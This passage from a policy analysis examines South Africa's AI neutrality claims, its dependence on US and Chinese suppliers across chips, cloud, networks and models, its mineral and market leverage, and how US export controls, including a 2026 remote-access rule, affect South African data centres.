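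South Africa may have had a more cautious option. The Council can grant observer status to non-members, so the government could have waited for the organisation to start work and then asked to observe, as Estonia does in Pax Silica. Observers would presumably have less influence over the organisation's rules. That is a respectable reason to join at the start for a government that wants Africa to have a stronger collective voice in international bodies, but it has little to do with neutrality.

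The claim that nobody invited South Africa to the American pact has better support. Malatsi has indicated as much, while Nzimande publicly thanked China for its invitation. It would be unfair to conclude that South Africa prefers China because it did not accept an American offer it never had. However, the lack of an offer explains only why the country is outside Pax Silica, not why it joined the Chinese-led body. It could have declined China's invitation or taken longer to answer, and there is no public sign that it ever asked Washington about joining Pax Silica.

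Defenders of the decision can also say, correctly, that non-alignment allows a country to belong to many organisations. Ramaphosa's 2023 letter lists the Non-Aligned Movement, the G20 and BRICS as places where South Africa pursues its interests, and Lamola made building coalitions part of his definition. But a doctrine this permissive rules out very little. If every membership counts as engagement, perhaps only a military alliance would break the policy, and that is unlikely to reassure American officials.

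*South Africa's non-alignment posture under the GNU*, a journal article on foreign policy under the coalition government, describes how policymakers justify relationships that Washington dislikes. They say they are open to states that some consider bad actors because they want a fairer, "multipolar" world, in which several powers have weight. This defence is more candid than a claim of neutrality, because a government that wants power spread more widely will often find new Chinese-led organisations more attractive than American ones, even if it takes no orders from Beijing.

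Founding WAICO is compatible with non-alignment as the South African government defines it, but hard to reconcile with neutrality in the ordinary sense. South Africa has not so far rejected a good American offer for fear of offending China, and WAICO has not begun to restrict its members' dealings with others. Either would weaken the case that membership is compatible with non-alignment.

### Who speaks for South Africa?

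According to Lamola, the Presidency sets foreign policy and DIRCO carries it out. He wrote that this arrangement prevents "freelancing" from being mistaken for South Africa's position. He may have been thinking of remarks by General Rudzani Maphwanya of the defence force, which the media had reported a few weeks earlier. DIRCO's *Clarification on South Africa's Foreign Policy Authority* (2025) said that the remarks did not represent government policy, and that nobody should take statements by departments not responsible for foreign policy as the government's official position.

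Read strictly, this rule applies to Malatsi. He is in charge of AI policy, but whether South Africa sides with Washington or Beijing is a foreign policy question. DIRCO does not appear to have corrected him, and it had little reason to, since only the one word conflicted with its policy.

Nzimande's authority was clearer in Shanghai. The constitution makes the national executive responsible for negotiating and signing international agreements, and the South African Government listed officials from the Presidency and the Treasury in his delegation. Malatsi, the minister who speaks of neutrality, also had staff on the trip, which was due to end with the signing. The government listed officials from his department and from the State IT Agency, which he oversees.

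The government gave the decision little prominence. Its notice on Nzimande's trip mentioned the expected signing towards the end, well below his tours of a science museum and an astronomy museum. Nzimande probably signed for South Africa, but this is not certain. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, names five of the foreign representatives who signed, none of them South African.

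The two ministers have not differed openly on WAICO, although Nzimande led the South African Communist Party for more than two decades and Malatsi's party, the DA, has generally been friendlier to the West than the ANC. Nzimande promised to help get the body running and Malatsi stressed how little it requires, but they were speaking to different audiences, Nzimande to his Chinese counterpart and Malatsi to a journalist asking about American pressure. Malatsi's department has also pursued Chinese partners. ITWeb reported that a delegation from the department held meetings in Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai about connectivity and digital skills.

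The ANC and the DA have fought over AI, but mainly over Malatsi's withdrawn draft policy. TechCentral reported that Khusela Diko, the ANC MP who chairs Parliament's communications committee, accused him of looking for a "scape-bot" to blame for the draft's fictitious sources, while Dean Macpherson, a fellow DA minister, defended him. On foreign policy, van Nieuwkerk found that the government was still committed to non-alignment despite ideological differences within the coalition.

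### Why has Washington not invited South Africa?

The US government has not explained this publicly. A likely reason is bad relations, which began well before WAICO existed. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on South African goods. Lamola denied that these were simply a punishment for foreign policy, since some countries faced higher rates, but he acknowledged that the government was working to limit the damage. That November, van Nieuwkerk thought the two administrations were unlikely to reach an accommodation in the short term.

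In March 2026, with the United States and Israel at war with Iran, the new US ambassador, Bozell, accused South Africa of abandoning non-alignment and complained that it had sent condolences for the death of Iran's supreme leader, according to eNCA's *Bozell slams SA 'insults' against the US*. Lamola then summoned him over remarks that seemed to question the authority of South African courts, according to Mail & Guardian's *Pretoria summons US ambassador as diplomatic strain grows with Washington* (2026). DIRCO's director-general, Zane Dangor, said afterwards that Bozell had apologised, according to allAfrica's *South Africa: U.S. Ambassador Apologises for Remarks*.

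Days later Dangor told Reuters that South Africa would not meet American demands to cut ties with Iran, drop the genocide case against Israel, scrap laws on Black economic empowerment or accept an American refugee programme for white South Africans (*South Africa rejects US pressure to distance itself from Iran*, 2026). None of these demands concerns AI, but Washington says it wants "trusted partners" for its supply chains, and it is unlikely to give priority to a government with which it has this many disputes.

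The quarrel may not be the whole explanation, and South Africa might have been left waiting even with a friendlier ambassador. No other African country has signed the Pax Silica Declaration either, though some get on well with Washington. BRICS membership evidently doesn't prevent a country from signing, since India and the United Arab Emirates are members and have both signed.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 23 September 2026, Lamola called the United States "an important strategic partner" and proposed working together on critical minerals, with more of the processing done in South Africa, according to SAnews' *SA remains committed to strengthening ties with US* (2026). He said South Africa had no objection to a trade agreement as long as it was fair and public. Pax Silica exists to arrange similar deals, so non-alignment would not necessarily stop South Africa from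 taking part.

Much of the event dealt with older grievances, though. Lamola rejected claims of a genocide against white South Africans as "fake news". He was still waiting for President Trump to sign an extension of the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which gives eligible African countries duty-free access to the American market. He also said that South Africa, a founding member of the G20, was ready to attend the group's next summit "if an invite is extended". South Africa is poorly placed to ask Washington for a seat in Pax Silica when it has not secured its seat at the G20.

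American companies have been less put off. Lamola noted that they have gone on operating in South Africa and making money.

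## What does South Africa need from each side, and what can it offer?

South Africa relies on American companies for AI chips, most of its cloud services and the strongest closed models. China supplies open-weight models, cheaper cloud services and much of South Africa's network equipment.

Malatsi's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies acknowledged the problem in April 2026, shortly before he withdrew its draft AI policy. The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) called for plans to "reduce the country's current hardware dependence on the US and China", TechCentral reported. Officials argued that relying on foreign infrastructure compromised the security of sensitive data, and they wanted more investment in local infrastructure. TechCentral pointed out that a data centre in Johannesburg can keep data in the country, but its owner still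 has to buy the hardware abroad.

South Africa doesn't rely equally on the United States and China at most layers of the AI stack, although the officials named them side by side as though it did.

### Electricity and chips

Electricity is the layer where South Africa depends least on either country. Eskom, the state-owned utility, generates most of it, mainly from coal. But there may not be enough. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) called electricity availability the primary constraint on data-centre growth, particularly in South Africa.

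South Africa's data centres had a capacity of 350 megawatts (MW) in July, less than 1% of the world total, according to Reuters' *South Africa's data centre 'gold rush' risks resource crunch* (2026). Eskom said it could meet their existing demand and that there was "no pressure on the grid". This is believable, since the almost daily power cuts of 2023 have eased considerably, but it is little guide to the next few years. In *Major SA data centre expansion plans emerge*, Carnie added up the projects companies had announced by February and found that they could raise demand by 1,000 MW, nearly three times the current capacity. Chris Yelland, an energy analyst, told Carnie that new data centres, electric vehicles and subsidised smelters would probably strain supplies by 2029 unless the country built power stations quickly.

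Yelland's date may be too early, because developers exaggerate their capacity. Bryce Allan of Teraco, South Africa's largest data-centre operator, complained to Reuters about "bragawatts" and said facilities take years to reach anything like half their advertised capacity.

Some data centre operators are arranging their own electricity supply. Teraco is building a 120 MW solar farm in the Free State and will send the power to its data centres over Eskom's lines (a practice called wheeling). The University of Cape Town article *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* calls such data centres "energy islands". The term is a bit misleading, because they still need the grid to carry the power and are reserving scarce capacity on it. China makes most of the world's solar panels, so relying on solar adds a Chinese supplier. This dependence is mild, because the panels keep working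 whatever happens to relations with their maker.

South Africa makes no AI chips, and the AI computing projects that companies have announced there mostly use chips from one American company, Nvidia. The best known is the Cape Town "AI factory" of Cassava Technologies, a group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. The site had more than 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026). Cassava hopes to have 40,000 across Africa by 2030, which it says would need more than 100 MW of power. It has also proposed a 20 MW site in Johannesburg, which could hold at most about 8,000 GPUs at the same power per GPU.

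Customers want the capacity. Bloomberg reported that the Cape Town site was already full and that Cassava was trying to raise as much as $1 billion from investors in the United States and the Middle East, mostly for more Nvidia chips. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, noted that the talks might not lead to a deal. SAIIA pointed out that Nvidia is also one of Cassava's shareholders. The American firm is therefore a supplier, partner and part-owner of Africa's most prominent AI computing company.

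A smaller project will use newer chips. Stratos Lab, a South African cloud provider, and two partners announced in August that they would install more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, in servers from the Taiwanese manufacturer Giga Computing. They did not disclose the cost or the starting date (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). The site is in Centurion, between Johannesburg and Pretoria (van Rooyen, 2026, *Nvidia's top AI chips are coming to a Centurion data centre*). One of the partners promised that local data would stay "truly sovereign" there. That may be fair for the data, but the chips come from an American company.

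The state has some computing power of its own at the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, which it already shares with the region. SAIIA suggested that South Africa could build on this centre, but it mainly serves researchers and is far too small to run AI services for the whole economy. It also relies on foreign hardware. Lengau, the supercomputer it launched in 2016, was a Dell machine with Intel processors.

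Switching is harder for chips than for anything else in the stack. AMD sells an alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it is also American, so buying from it would leave South Africa dependent on the United States. Huawei is the obvious Chinese alternative, but engineers would have to adapt and retest software written for Nvidia's chips. Popular open-weight models already run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the change is manageable for a company that only runs models. It would be much more work for one that trains them. Either company would also have to write off its Nvidia servers or sell them second-hand.

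### Data centres and cloud services

Two kinds of company operate at this layer. Data-centre landlords provide the building, power and cooling, while cloud companies own servers and rent out their use. American companies lead in both.

Teraco, owned by the American company Digital Realty, is the largest landlord, with nearly 190 MW and about 670 customers. If Carnie's figure for Teraco and Reuters' national figure measure the same thing, Teraco has more than half of South Africa's data-centre capacity. Another American landlord, Equinix, has bought land in Johannesburg and Cape Town for a further 160 MW as part of a R7.5 billion ($438 million) plan, according to BusinessTech's *US tech giant from Silicon Valley buys R890 million worth of land* (2026). African competitors include Cassava's own data-centre company. MTN, the South African mobile operator, has formed a data-centre venture with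 an investor from the United Arab Emirates.

Microsoft promised in March 2025 to spend R5.4 billion (about $300 million) in South Africa by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier R20.4 billion. Microsoft's local chief executive said its South African data centre, which opened in 2019, was the country's first from a very large cloud provider, according to SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026). Amazon, Google and Oracle also rent out services from groups of data centres in the country, known as cloud regions.

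Huawei Cloud is the main Chinese competitor, with three data centres in the country. Adams described one of its executives pitching a bundle of Huawei's cloud and the DeepSeek model to African technology companies. The price was reportedly more than 90% below the alternatives in some cases. It isn't clear which alternatives these were, and an introductory price can rise once customers have switched. Even so, a discount close to that size would tempt a hospital or a small bank, and might persuade an American rival to lower its prices.

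Alibaba Cloud reaches South African customers through BCX, a local IT company that agreed in September 2022 to bring Alibaba's cloud technology to the country, according to Ishmael in *Alliances in a Shifting Global Order*. BCX belongs to Telkom, in which the South African state is a large shareholder. A BCX customer can sign a contract with a South African company under South African law, but still relies on Alibaba to maintain and update the underlying technology.

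Moving between cloud providers is moderately hard. An organisation can copy ordinary files and standard programs to another provider in weeks or months. Moving is harder if its systems rely on one provider's own database, security tools or AI services, because staff will have to rewrite parts of those systems. TechCentral warned that the choices South African organisations are making now will carry long-term switching costs, and that government purchasing rules don't account for the geopolitical side of those choices. Buyers can limit the costs by using standard software and keeping a second copy of their data elsewhere.

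### Networks, models and applications

China is strongest in telecoms equipment. Adams noted that Huawei has played a major part in building South Africa's fibre network and also supplies its mobile operators. The main alternatives for mobile equipment, Ericsson and Nokia, are Swedish and Finnish, so an operator could drop its Chinese supplier without turning to an American one. American companies matter more in other parts of the network. Cisco makes routers, and Google and Meta have helped pay for some of the newest undersea cables that land in South Africa.

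Replacing mobile equipment means sending engineers to thousands of masts, and an operator that did it all at once would throw away equipment with years of use left. Replacing each item as it wears out would cost far less but might take a decade. MTN's chief executive, Ralph Mupita, warned in March that the industry might split into two sets of standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Small economies would then have to pick between two smaller and probably more expensive ranges of equipment.

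Models are much easier to change. A company that uses an American closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can often send the same requests to a competitor after a few days' work, although it should check the new model's answers before relying on them. It can also download a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or Qwen. SAIIA reported that Chinese open-weight models now account for a larger share of global downloads than American ones. But it noted that Chinese firms have begun to hold back their best systems, so South African users can't assume the free models will keep up with the paid ones.

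Buyers can also get open-weight models from outside China. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, along with their training data and methods, and in October 2026 Cassava announced that it would offer them from its own data centres, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. Nvidia can afford to give away models because it sells the chips they run on. Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released some open-weight models. Mistral is a useful option for a government that wants to avoid both powers, though its models generally run on Nvidia chips.

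South Africa's own models are small. The best known is InkubaLM, which the Johannesburg company Lelapa AI trained on isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages. SAIIA called it a rare model that African teams both built and own. It has about 400 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. InkubaLM can help with tasks such as translation or sorting messages in languages that foreign developers neglect, but it can't replace a general assistant.

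South African companies are most active in applications. Aerobotics, for example, uses AI to help farmers monitor crops and control pests, with support from an Nvidia programme for start-ups. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* describes the leading African countries' use of both powers' technology as "mix and match". In agriculture, they have used American capital and research alongside Chinese infrastructure and training.

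### A hospital with two possible stacks

Suppose a private hospital in Johannesburg wants an AI assistant to summarise patients' notes for its doctors. It first buys access to a closed American model through an American company's cloud. A year later, it downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on Nvidia chips it rents from a South African cloud company in Johannesburg.

| | Closed American model in a US-owned cloud | Chinese open-weight model on rented Nvidia chips |
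|---|---|---|
| Who could raise the price? | The model's developer or the cloud company | The local cloud company, but not Alibaba |
| Who could stop the service quickly? | The model's developer or the cloud company | The local cloud company or its landlord |
| Who could stop it slowly? | The developer, by retiring the version the hospital uses | Nvidia or the US government, by withholding new chips |
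| Who could reach the notes? | The cloud company, and American authorities through it | The local cloud company, and South African authorities through it |
| What would leaving involve? | Testing another model and adapting the software | Moving the same model to other machines |

The two arrangements are also priced differently. The American companies charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes, and Baker McKenzie noted that AI pricing is generally moving this way. A hospital that rents chips pays by the hour, however little it uses them. If a server costs R800 an hour, each summary costs 20 cents when doctors send 4,000 requests in an hour, but R20 when they send only 40 in a quiet hour at night. Renting chips therefore suits a busy hospital group better than a small clinic.

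In the first arrangement, storing the notes on a server in Johannesburg gives patients limited protection, because American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data abroad. The hospital can encrypt its stored notes and keep the keys, but the server must normally decrypt each note before summarising it because the model needs readable text. Some newer chips can shield the text from the cloud company's staff during this step, but the hospital still has to trust that the provider has set them up properly.

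The second arrangement keeps the notes away from Alibaba, because Qwen is a file and doesn't send anything to China by itself. The hospital should still check the software that runs the model for unwanted connections, and test the model for bias and hidden flaws, which are hard to find by inspecting billions of numbers. DeepSeek's own app, by contrast, sends the user's text to servers in China. If the hospital used Huawei Cloud's version of DeepSeek, a Chinese company would operate the servers, and Adams warned that this could expose the data to Chinese law even in South Africa.

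The second arrangement gives the hospital more control, but patients could suffer if Qwen makes more mistakes than the American model. The hospital also needs engineers to update the system and protect it from hackers, which the American cloud company would largely have done.

Combining an American chip with a Chinese model does not spread the hospital's risk, because a service that needs both will stop if either fails. Suppose the hospital has a 5% chance each year of losing access to any given supplier, and the risks are unrelated. If the service needs two suppliers at once, the hospital has a 9.75% chance of losing it each year. If each supplier can do the whole job, that chance falls to 0.25%. Only the second approach makes the hospital safer, and it costs more because the hospital has to keep a spare.

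Open-weight models are a partial exception. Alibaba can't take back the hospital's copy of Qwen, so using the Chinese model adds little risk that the service will suddenly stop. But the hospital still needs chips, and in South Africa these are nearly always Nvidia's. The second arrangement therefore replaces an American dependence that could end the service overnight with one that would take longer to disrupt it. If nobody could buy new Nvidia chips, the existing servers would keep running for several years before they became too old or too few. That would give the hospital time to find a replacement, which would help a good deal in a dispute that might last only months.

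### Ownership or control?

SAIIA argues that whoever owns the infrastructure has authority over it, so a country that rents its infrastructure has sovereignty only on the owner's terms. It cites a Stanford survey of commercial "sovereign AI" products, which found that most only change the form of a country's dependence, because the data may stay in the country but the chips and expertise remain foreign. SAIIA recommends that South Africa pool computing power with its neighbours, support small open-source models, and work with its BRICS partners to finance shared computing and buy chips collectively.

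Bramley Maetsa, who works on digital innovation at the energy company Sasol, puts less weight on ownership. In *Sovereignty AI* (2026), he suggests asking who holds the encryption keys, whose law applies, who controls the price, and who can move the work elsewhere if conditions change. He would let government bodies run low-risk tasks on ordinary commercial clouds, but allow work in areas such as health, policing and tax only where South Africa could enforce stricter terms.

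Maetsa's approach is more practical. South Africa could own every data centre on its territory and still depend on Nvidia, as Cassava does. Without owning any infrastructure, a hospital can still insist on holding its own encryption keys and being able to switch suppliers. SAIIA is right, though, that contracts have limits, because a customer can sue a supplier that cuts it off, but a South African court can't provide replacement chips.

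Collective purchasing would also be difficult. SAIIA itself notes that Africa has only about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. India and Brazil would bring far more demand, but India has joined Pax Silica and may prefer to negotiate with Washington on its own.

In *SA needs sovereign tech infrastructure, not just foreign server farms*, Mohapeloa proposed turning to Europe, which is also caught between American and Chinese technology. He helps run a company that wants to build satellites for African governments, so he has a commercial interest in public spending on sovereign infrastructure. His idea is still sensible for networks and models, where Ericsson, Nokia and Mistral offer real alternatives. It would help less with chips and cloud services, which Europe buys largely from American companies.

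### Do platinum and manganese give South Africa bargaining power?

South Africa mines about 70% of the world's platinum and about 38% of its manganese. Adams argued that such minerals give the country more influence over AI than any other African country has. He described the Bushveld Complex, the world's largest deposit of platinum-group metals, as a source of leverage and complained that the draft AI policy left that leverage unused.

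Advocates tend to quote South Africa's share of world reserves, which for the platinum group is larger than its share of mined output. The country holds nearly 83% of platinum-group reserves and over 30% of manganese reserves, according to Intelpoint's *South Africa holds nearly 83% of global platinum group metal reserves*, which used US Geological Survey (USGS) figures. Adams gave 88% for the platinum group, possibly from an older estimate. Reserves are ore that companies have found but not yet mined, and could extract profitably at today's prices. They show who is likely to supply the world in 2050. The mined share is a better guide to present bargaining power, because a manufacturer that needs metal this year depends on what the mines are producing now.

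Even a very large share of the supply matters only if AI companies need the metal. They do use platinum-group metals, in small amounts and mostly outside the AI chip itself:

- Platinum and ruthenium help form the magnetic layers in hard disks, which data centres use to store large amounts of data.
- Palladium goes into some capacitors, the small parts that steady the flow of current on a circuit board, and into the coating on connectors.
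- Manufacturers use platinum and rhodium in the equipment that makes glass fibre, which goes into the circuit boards.
- Iridium containers hold molten material while manufacturers grow some of the crystals used in electronics.

Manganese is less directly connected to AI. Steelmakers use around nine-tenths of it. Some goes into batteries, and a little into the magnetic cores of power supplies, including those in servers.

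AI hardware depends on South African metals, but the country could not use that dependence to hold up the industry. An AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and contains very little platinum. If the metal became scarce, server makers could pay several times the normal price with little effect on their total costs. Jewellers and carmakers, who use platinum-group metals to clean exhaust fumes, would feel the shortage much sooner. Electronics companies could also draw on stocks and recycled metal, or use less.

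South Africa would probably do better to restrict a minor metal such as ruthenium. IPA (2026), the platinum industry's association, explains that miners always produce these metals together, with platinum and palladium making up 86% of the total by mass. Mining companies could therefore keep selling the two main metals while the government limited exports of ruthenium, which matters more to electronics and earns the country much less. This is the most plausible form of the threat, but it would still be risky because the United States could respond by restricting chips, which South Africa would find much harder to replace.

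Export controls would also face practical obstacles. Mining companies such as Impala Platinum and Sibanye-Stillwater own the metals, so the government would have to impose the controls on an industry that employs many people. Sibanye-Stillwater also owns platinum-group mines in Montana, so it would have operations on both sides of the dispute.

The minerals still have some value in a negotiation. South Africa supplied 49% of American platinum imports and 37% of palladium imports between 2021 and 2024, according to USGS's *Platinum-Group Metals* (2026). Russia was the next largest source of palladium, with 36%, and Washington would hardly want to depend on Moscow instead. American officials therefore have a good reason to keep trade with South Africa going, but they wouldn't necessarily offer chips in return, since they can already buy the metal on the open market.

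Manganese matters more to China. Mining Weekly (2026) reported that in 2025 China needed record volumes of iron ore, manganese and other steel-related metals. South Africa might use this demand to seek better terms on trade or investment. But it needs Chinese buyers about as much as they need its ore, and China already gives away the AI models that South Africa most wants from it.

South Africa can gain more by offering its minerals than by threatening to withhold them. It can promise reliable supplies and ask for local processing plants and investment in return, much as Foreign Minister Lamola did in New York. The money in Pax Silica's minerals fund suggests that Washington would be interested in principle. Such a deal could bring jobs and export earnings, and perhaps goodwill when South African companies want chips, but it would be much more about mining than AI.

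### The market and the data centres

South Africa's customers may be a better asset than its mines. The country is Africa's largest economy, with big banks, insurers, retailers and mobile operators that can afford AI services. Adams cited an estimate that South Africa's data-centre market was worth $2.16 billion in 2024.

Forecasts of the market's growth are unreliable. The research firm Arizton expects the South African market to reach $5 billion by 2031, Reuters reported. Another firm, Mordor Intelligence, expects the market for the whole of Africa to reach only $4.36 billion in the same year, according to ITWeb. They may define the market differently, but neither figure would give a minister much leverage over Microsoft. TechCabal's *South Africa plans incentives as data centres gain "critical" status* reported that investors have announced projects worth about R50 billion ($2.7 billion)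 over three years. Though large for South Africa, that sum is very small for the companies involved, which invest across the world.

Its position within Africa is more impressive. Estimates vary because they measure different things. Wesgro's *Overview of the Global and African Data Centre Landscape* (2026), from the Western Cape's investment agency, puts the country's share of capacity in sub-Saharan Africa at over half, while BusinessTech put its share of the regional total at about three-quarters. A company that wants to serve several African countries from one place has good reasons to choose South Africa, including its undersea cables and existing data centres.

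President Ramaphosa made this case to American investors in California in November. He offered solar and wind resources, a sophisticated financial system and access to the African market, and suggested that companies could build on the sites of old power stations, according to SAnews' *South Africa an AI infrastructure investment destination of choice* (2026). Those sites are a clever choice because they usually already have strong grid connections, although the country would still need to replace the electricity the old stations produced. Ramaphosa asked investors to share knowledge, support local companies and train workers. He also said at Stanford University that South Africa must help develop AI, not just host data centres, according to SAnews' *South Africa is more than a data centre host* (2026).

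Hosting data centres gives South Africa some power because a company can't move one once it is built. The government can tax it, inspect it and require it to follow local law. Banks and hospitals that want their data nearby also give cloud companies a reason to stay. But the company keeps control of the services inside the building, and can send its next shipment of chips to Kenya or Egypt if it dislikes the rules. Data centres also place burdens on the country that the investment figures leave out. Foxglove, a campaign group, opposed an Equinix data centre in Cape Town, saying there was too little information about how much water the site would use.

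South Africa has the most bargaining power before a company builds, while the company still needs land, permits and a grid connection. Adams wanted the government to use that power. He supported minimum terms for foreign investments of more than R500 million (about $30 million) in computing infrastructure, and a rule requiring companies to report large amounts of computing power. He also wanted investors to share technology and guarantee South African control over data.

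These are reasonable demands, and they would apply equally to Microsoft and Huawei, which should appeal to a government that says it isn't choosing sides. But Adams probably overestimates how much companies would concede. They might agree to train engineers and let customers hold their own encryption keys and leave more easily, because they would give up little by doing so. They are far less likely to hand over valuable technology for access to a market with under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. And neither Microsoft nor Cassava can guarantee a supply of American chips, because neither company decides who may export them.

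## Could either power restrict South Africa's access?

Washington and Beijing could each restrict what South Africa buys, and its neutrality would offer little protection under current rules. American officials decide whether a chip sale needs a licence based on where the buyer is, who owns it and whom it serves. The Chinese government has proposed controls that depend on the type of technology and how it leaves China. Suppliers and investors can also limit access even when no rule requires it. Any of these limits could undermine Malatsi's claim that neutrality keeps the best technology within reach.

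Access could shrink in five ways:

| What could happen | Who would decide | Does coalition membership matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A refused export licence for chips | The US Commerce Department | Not under current rules |
| A lower place in the queue for scarce chips | Mainly Nvidia and other sellers | Not formally, though members may get help with buying |
| Lost financing | Investors, banks and governments | Partly, because Pax Silica members share investment opportunities |
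| Withdrawal of a cloud or model service | The supplier, or its government through sanctions | No |
| A ban on new model releases | Mainly the Chinese government | Not in the current draft |

A refused licence leaves a record, but a company that slips down Nvidia's queue may see only a later delivery date, which Nvidia doesn't have to explain.

### How does a Johannesburg company buy advanced chips?

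The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its rules apply to chips worldwide. If a Johannesburg company orders servers with Nvidia chips from a Taiwanese manufacturer, American law applies even if the servers never pass through the United States, because American technology went into the chips. The November 2026 changes do not alter this reach, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

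The seller does most of the checking, since it could face penalties for a mistake. Roughly, these are the steps:

1. The seller establishes whether the chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls. Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, including the B300, are.
2. It looks up the destination. South Africa is not one of the countries for which every buyer needs a licence.
3. It finds out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If either is in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, the sale needs a licence wherever the chips are going.
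4. It asks what the data centre will do with the chips, and checks the buyer against US government blacklists. Certain military uses need a licence, as does renting a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.
5. After delivery, the data centre has to keep checking. It may need a licence to resell the servers, move them to another country or take on a large Chinese customer.

A South African company that serves local banks would not normally need a licence under these rules, so US officials would have no application to refuse.

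South Africa gets this easy treatment because of the country groups in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group D contains countries that worry American officials for reasons such as national security or missile technology. South Africa is instead in Group A, which is for members of international arms-control arrangements, several of which it joined after giving up its nuclear weapons. Egypt, which competes with South Africa for data centres, is in a part of Group D to which chip exports need licences. So are Qatar and Kazakhstan, although both have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Signing may help a government get licences approved, but for now South African buyers mostly don't need them.

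The headquarters test is stricter. It dates from November 2023, the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, and applies even when the buyer is located outside China. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for such sales. Huawei Cloud would therefore need Washington's approval to put Nvidia's best chips in its South African data centres.

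Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo are also under American arms embargoes, which complicates South Africa's hope of serving the region. A Zimbabwean bank would need a licence to keep its own advanced chips in Johannesburg, though it could rent a modest number from a South African company without one.

### The country tiers of 2025

For a few months in 2025, it looked as if a country's access to advanced chips would depend much more on its relations with Washington. In January, days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted the whole world into tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners would have faced few limits, while China and other embargoed countries would have stayed largely shut out. South Africa was in the large middle tier, so its companies would have shared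 a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exemptions for small orders.

That cap would probably not have mattered soon, because Cassava's Cape Town site had just over 2,000 chips. The ranking itself was more important. South African companies would have needed permission for large orders, whatever they planned to do with the chips, because their country was not a close enough ally.

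The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. American officials created a worldwide ranking by regulation and dropped it within four months, so South Africa can't take its present position for granted.

### A Johannesburg operator with a Chinese customer

Under the old controls, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

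The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a data centre anywhere in the world to have a licence to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Exporters also need a licence to sell chips to a data centre if they know it will provide that much computing power to such a company.

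The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. The B300 is much faster, so about 200 to 225 would be enough. The planned site in Centurion is small by international standards, but it would have more than 400 B300s and would exceed the limit if Chinese customers rented a little over half of them.

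Suppose a Johannesburg operator was already renting 800 H100s to an AI company from Shanghai when the rule took effect. The customer has access to about 12.6 million TPP, which is over the limit. To keep renting out all 800 chips, the operator must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS will consider applications case by case. The operator could instead get under the limit by cutting the customer back to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP.

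Moving the other 100 chips to a second site might not help because, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres together if they share work and data as one system. The customer also could not avoid the rule by signing through a South African subsidiary, because the operator has to consider the customer's ultimate parent. The operator could keep serving the customer without a licence if the chips only ran commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

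If the operator ignored the rule, its installed chips would keep working, but it could face restrictions on future purchases. That would be a serious penalty for a company that has to replace its chips every few years, so most operators would probably drop the customer rather than break the rule.

A large South African data centre cannot treat Chinese and American customers alike and still count on buying American chips, even if the government calls itself neutral. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule's purpose as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI.) The rule applies whether or not South Africa belongs to Pax Silica, and leaving WAICO would not exempt its companies.

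### Could Washington make South African buyers get licences?

The United States could restrict South Africa's access fairly easily. The November rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. The commerce secretary can add other countries, including South Africa, after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

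The five countries don't fit neatly into either coalition. Singapore was among the first signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration and signed the follow-up declaration in San Francisco only days before the country appeared on the list. Brazil and Indonesia helped found WAICO. American officials had little diplomatic reason to annoy a partner, so their stated concern about diversion seems sincere, at least in Singapore's case.

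Brazil's inclusion is the most worrying for South Africa. Both are BRICS members and WAICO founders, and Brazil was also in Group A and outside Group D, yet this did not protect it. South Africa has a much smaller data-centre industry than Brazil, so it has fewer chips to divert. That could change if it succeeds in becoming a regional hub.

Adding South Africa to the list would hurt local companies most. In the five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, so Microsoft could still bring chips to its South African data centres. Cassava and Stratos Lab would probably need licences. Customers who couldn't wait for those licences might move to an American cloud, which would leave the country more dependent on the United States.

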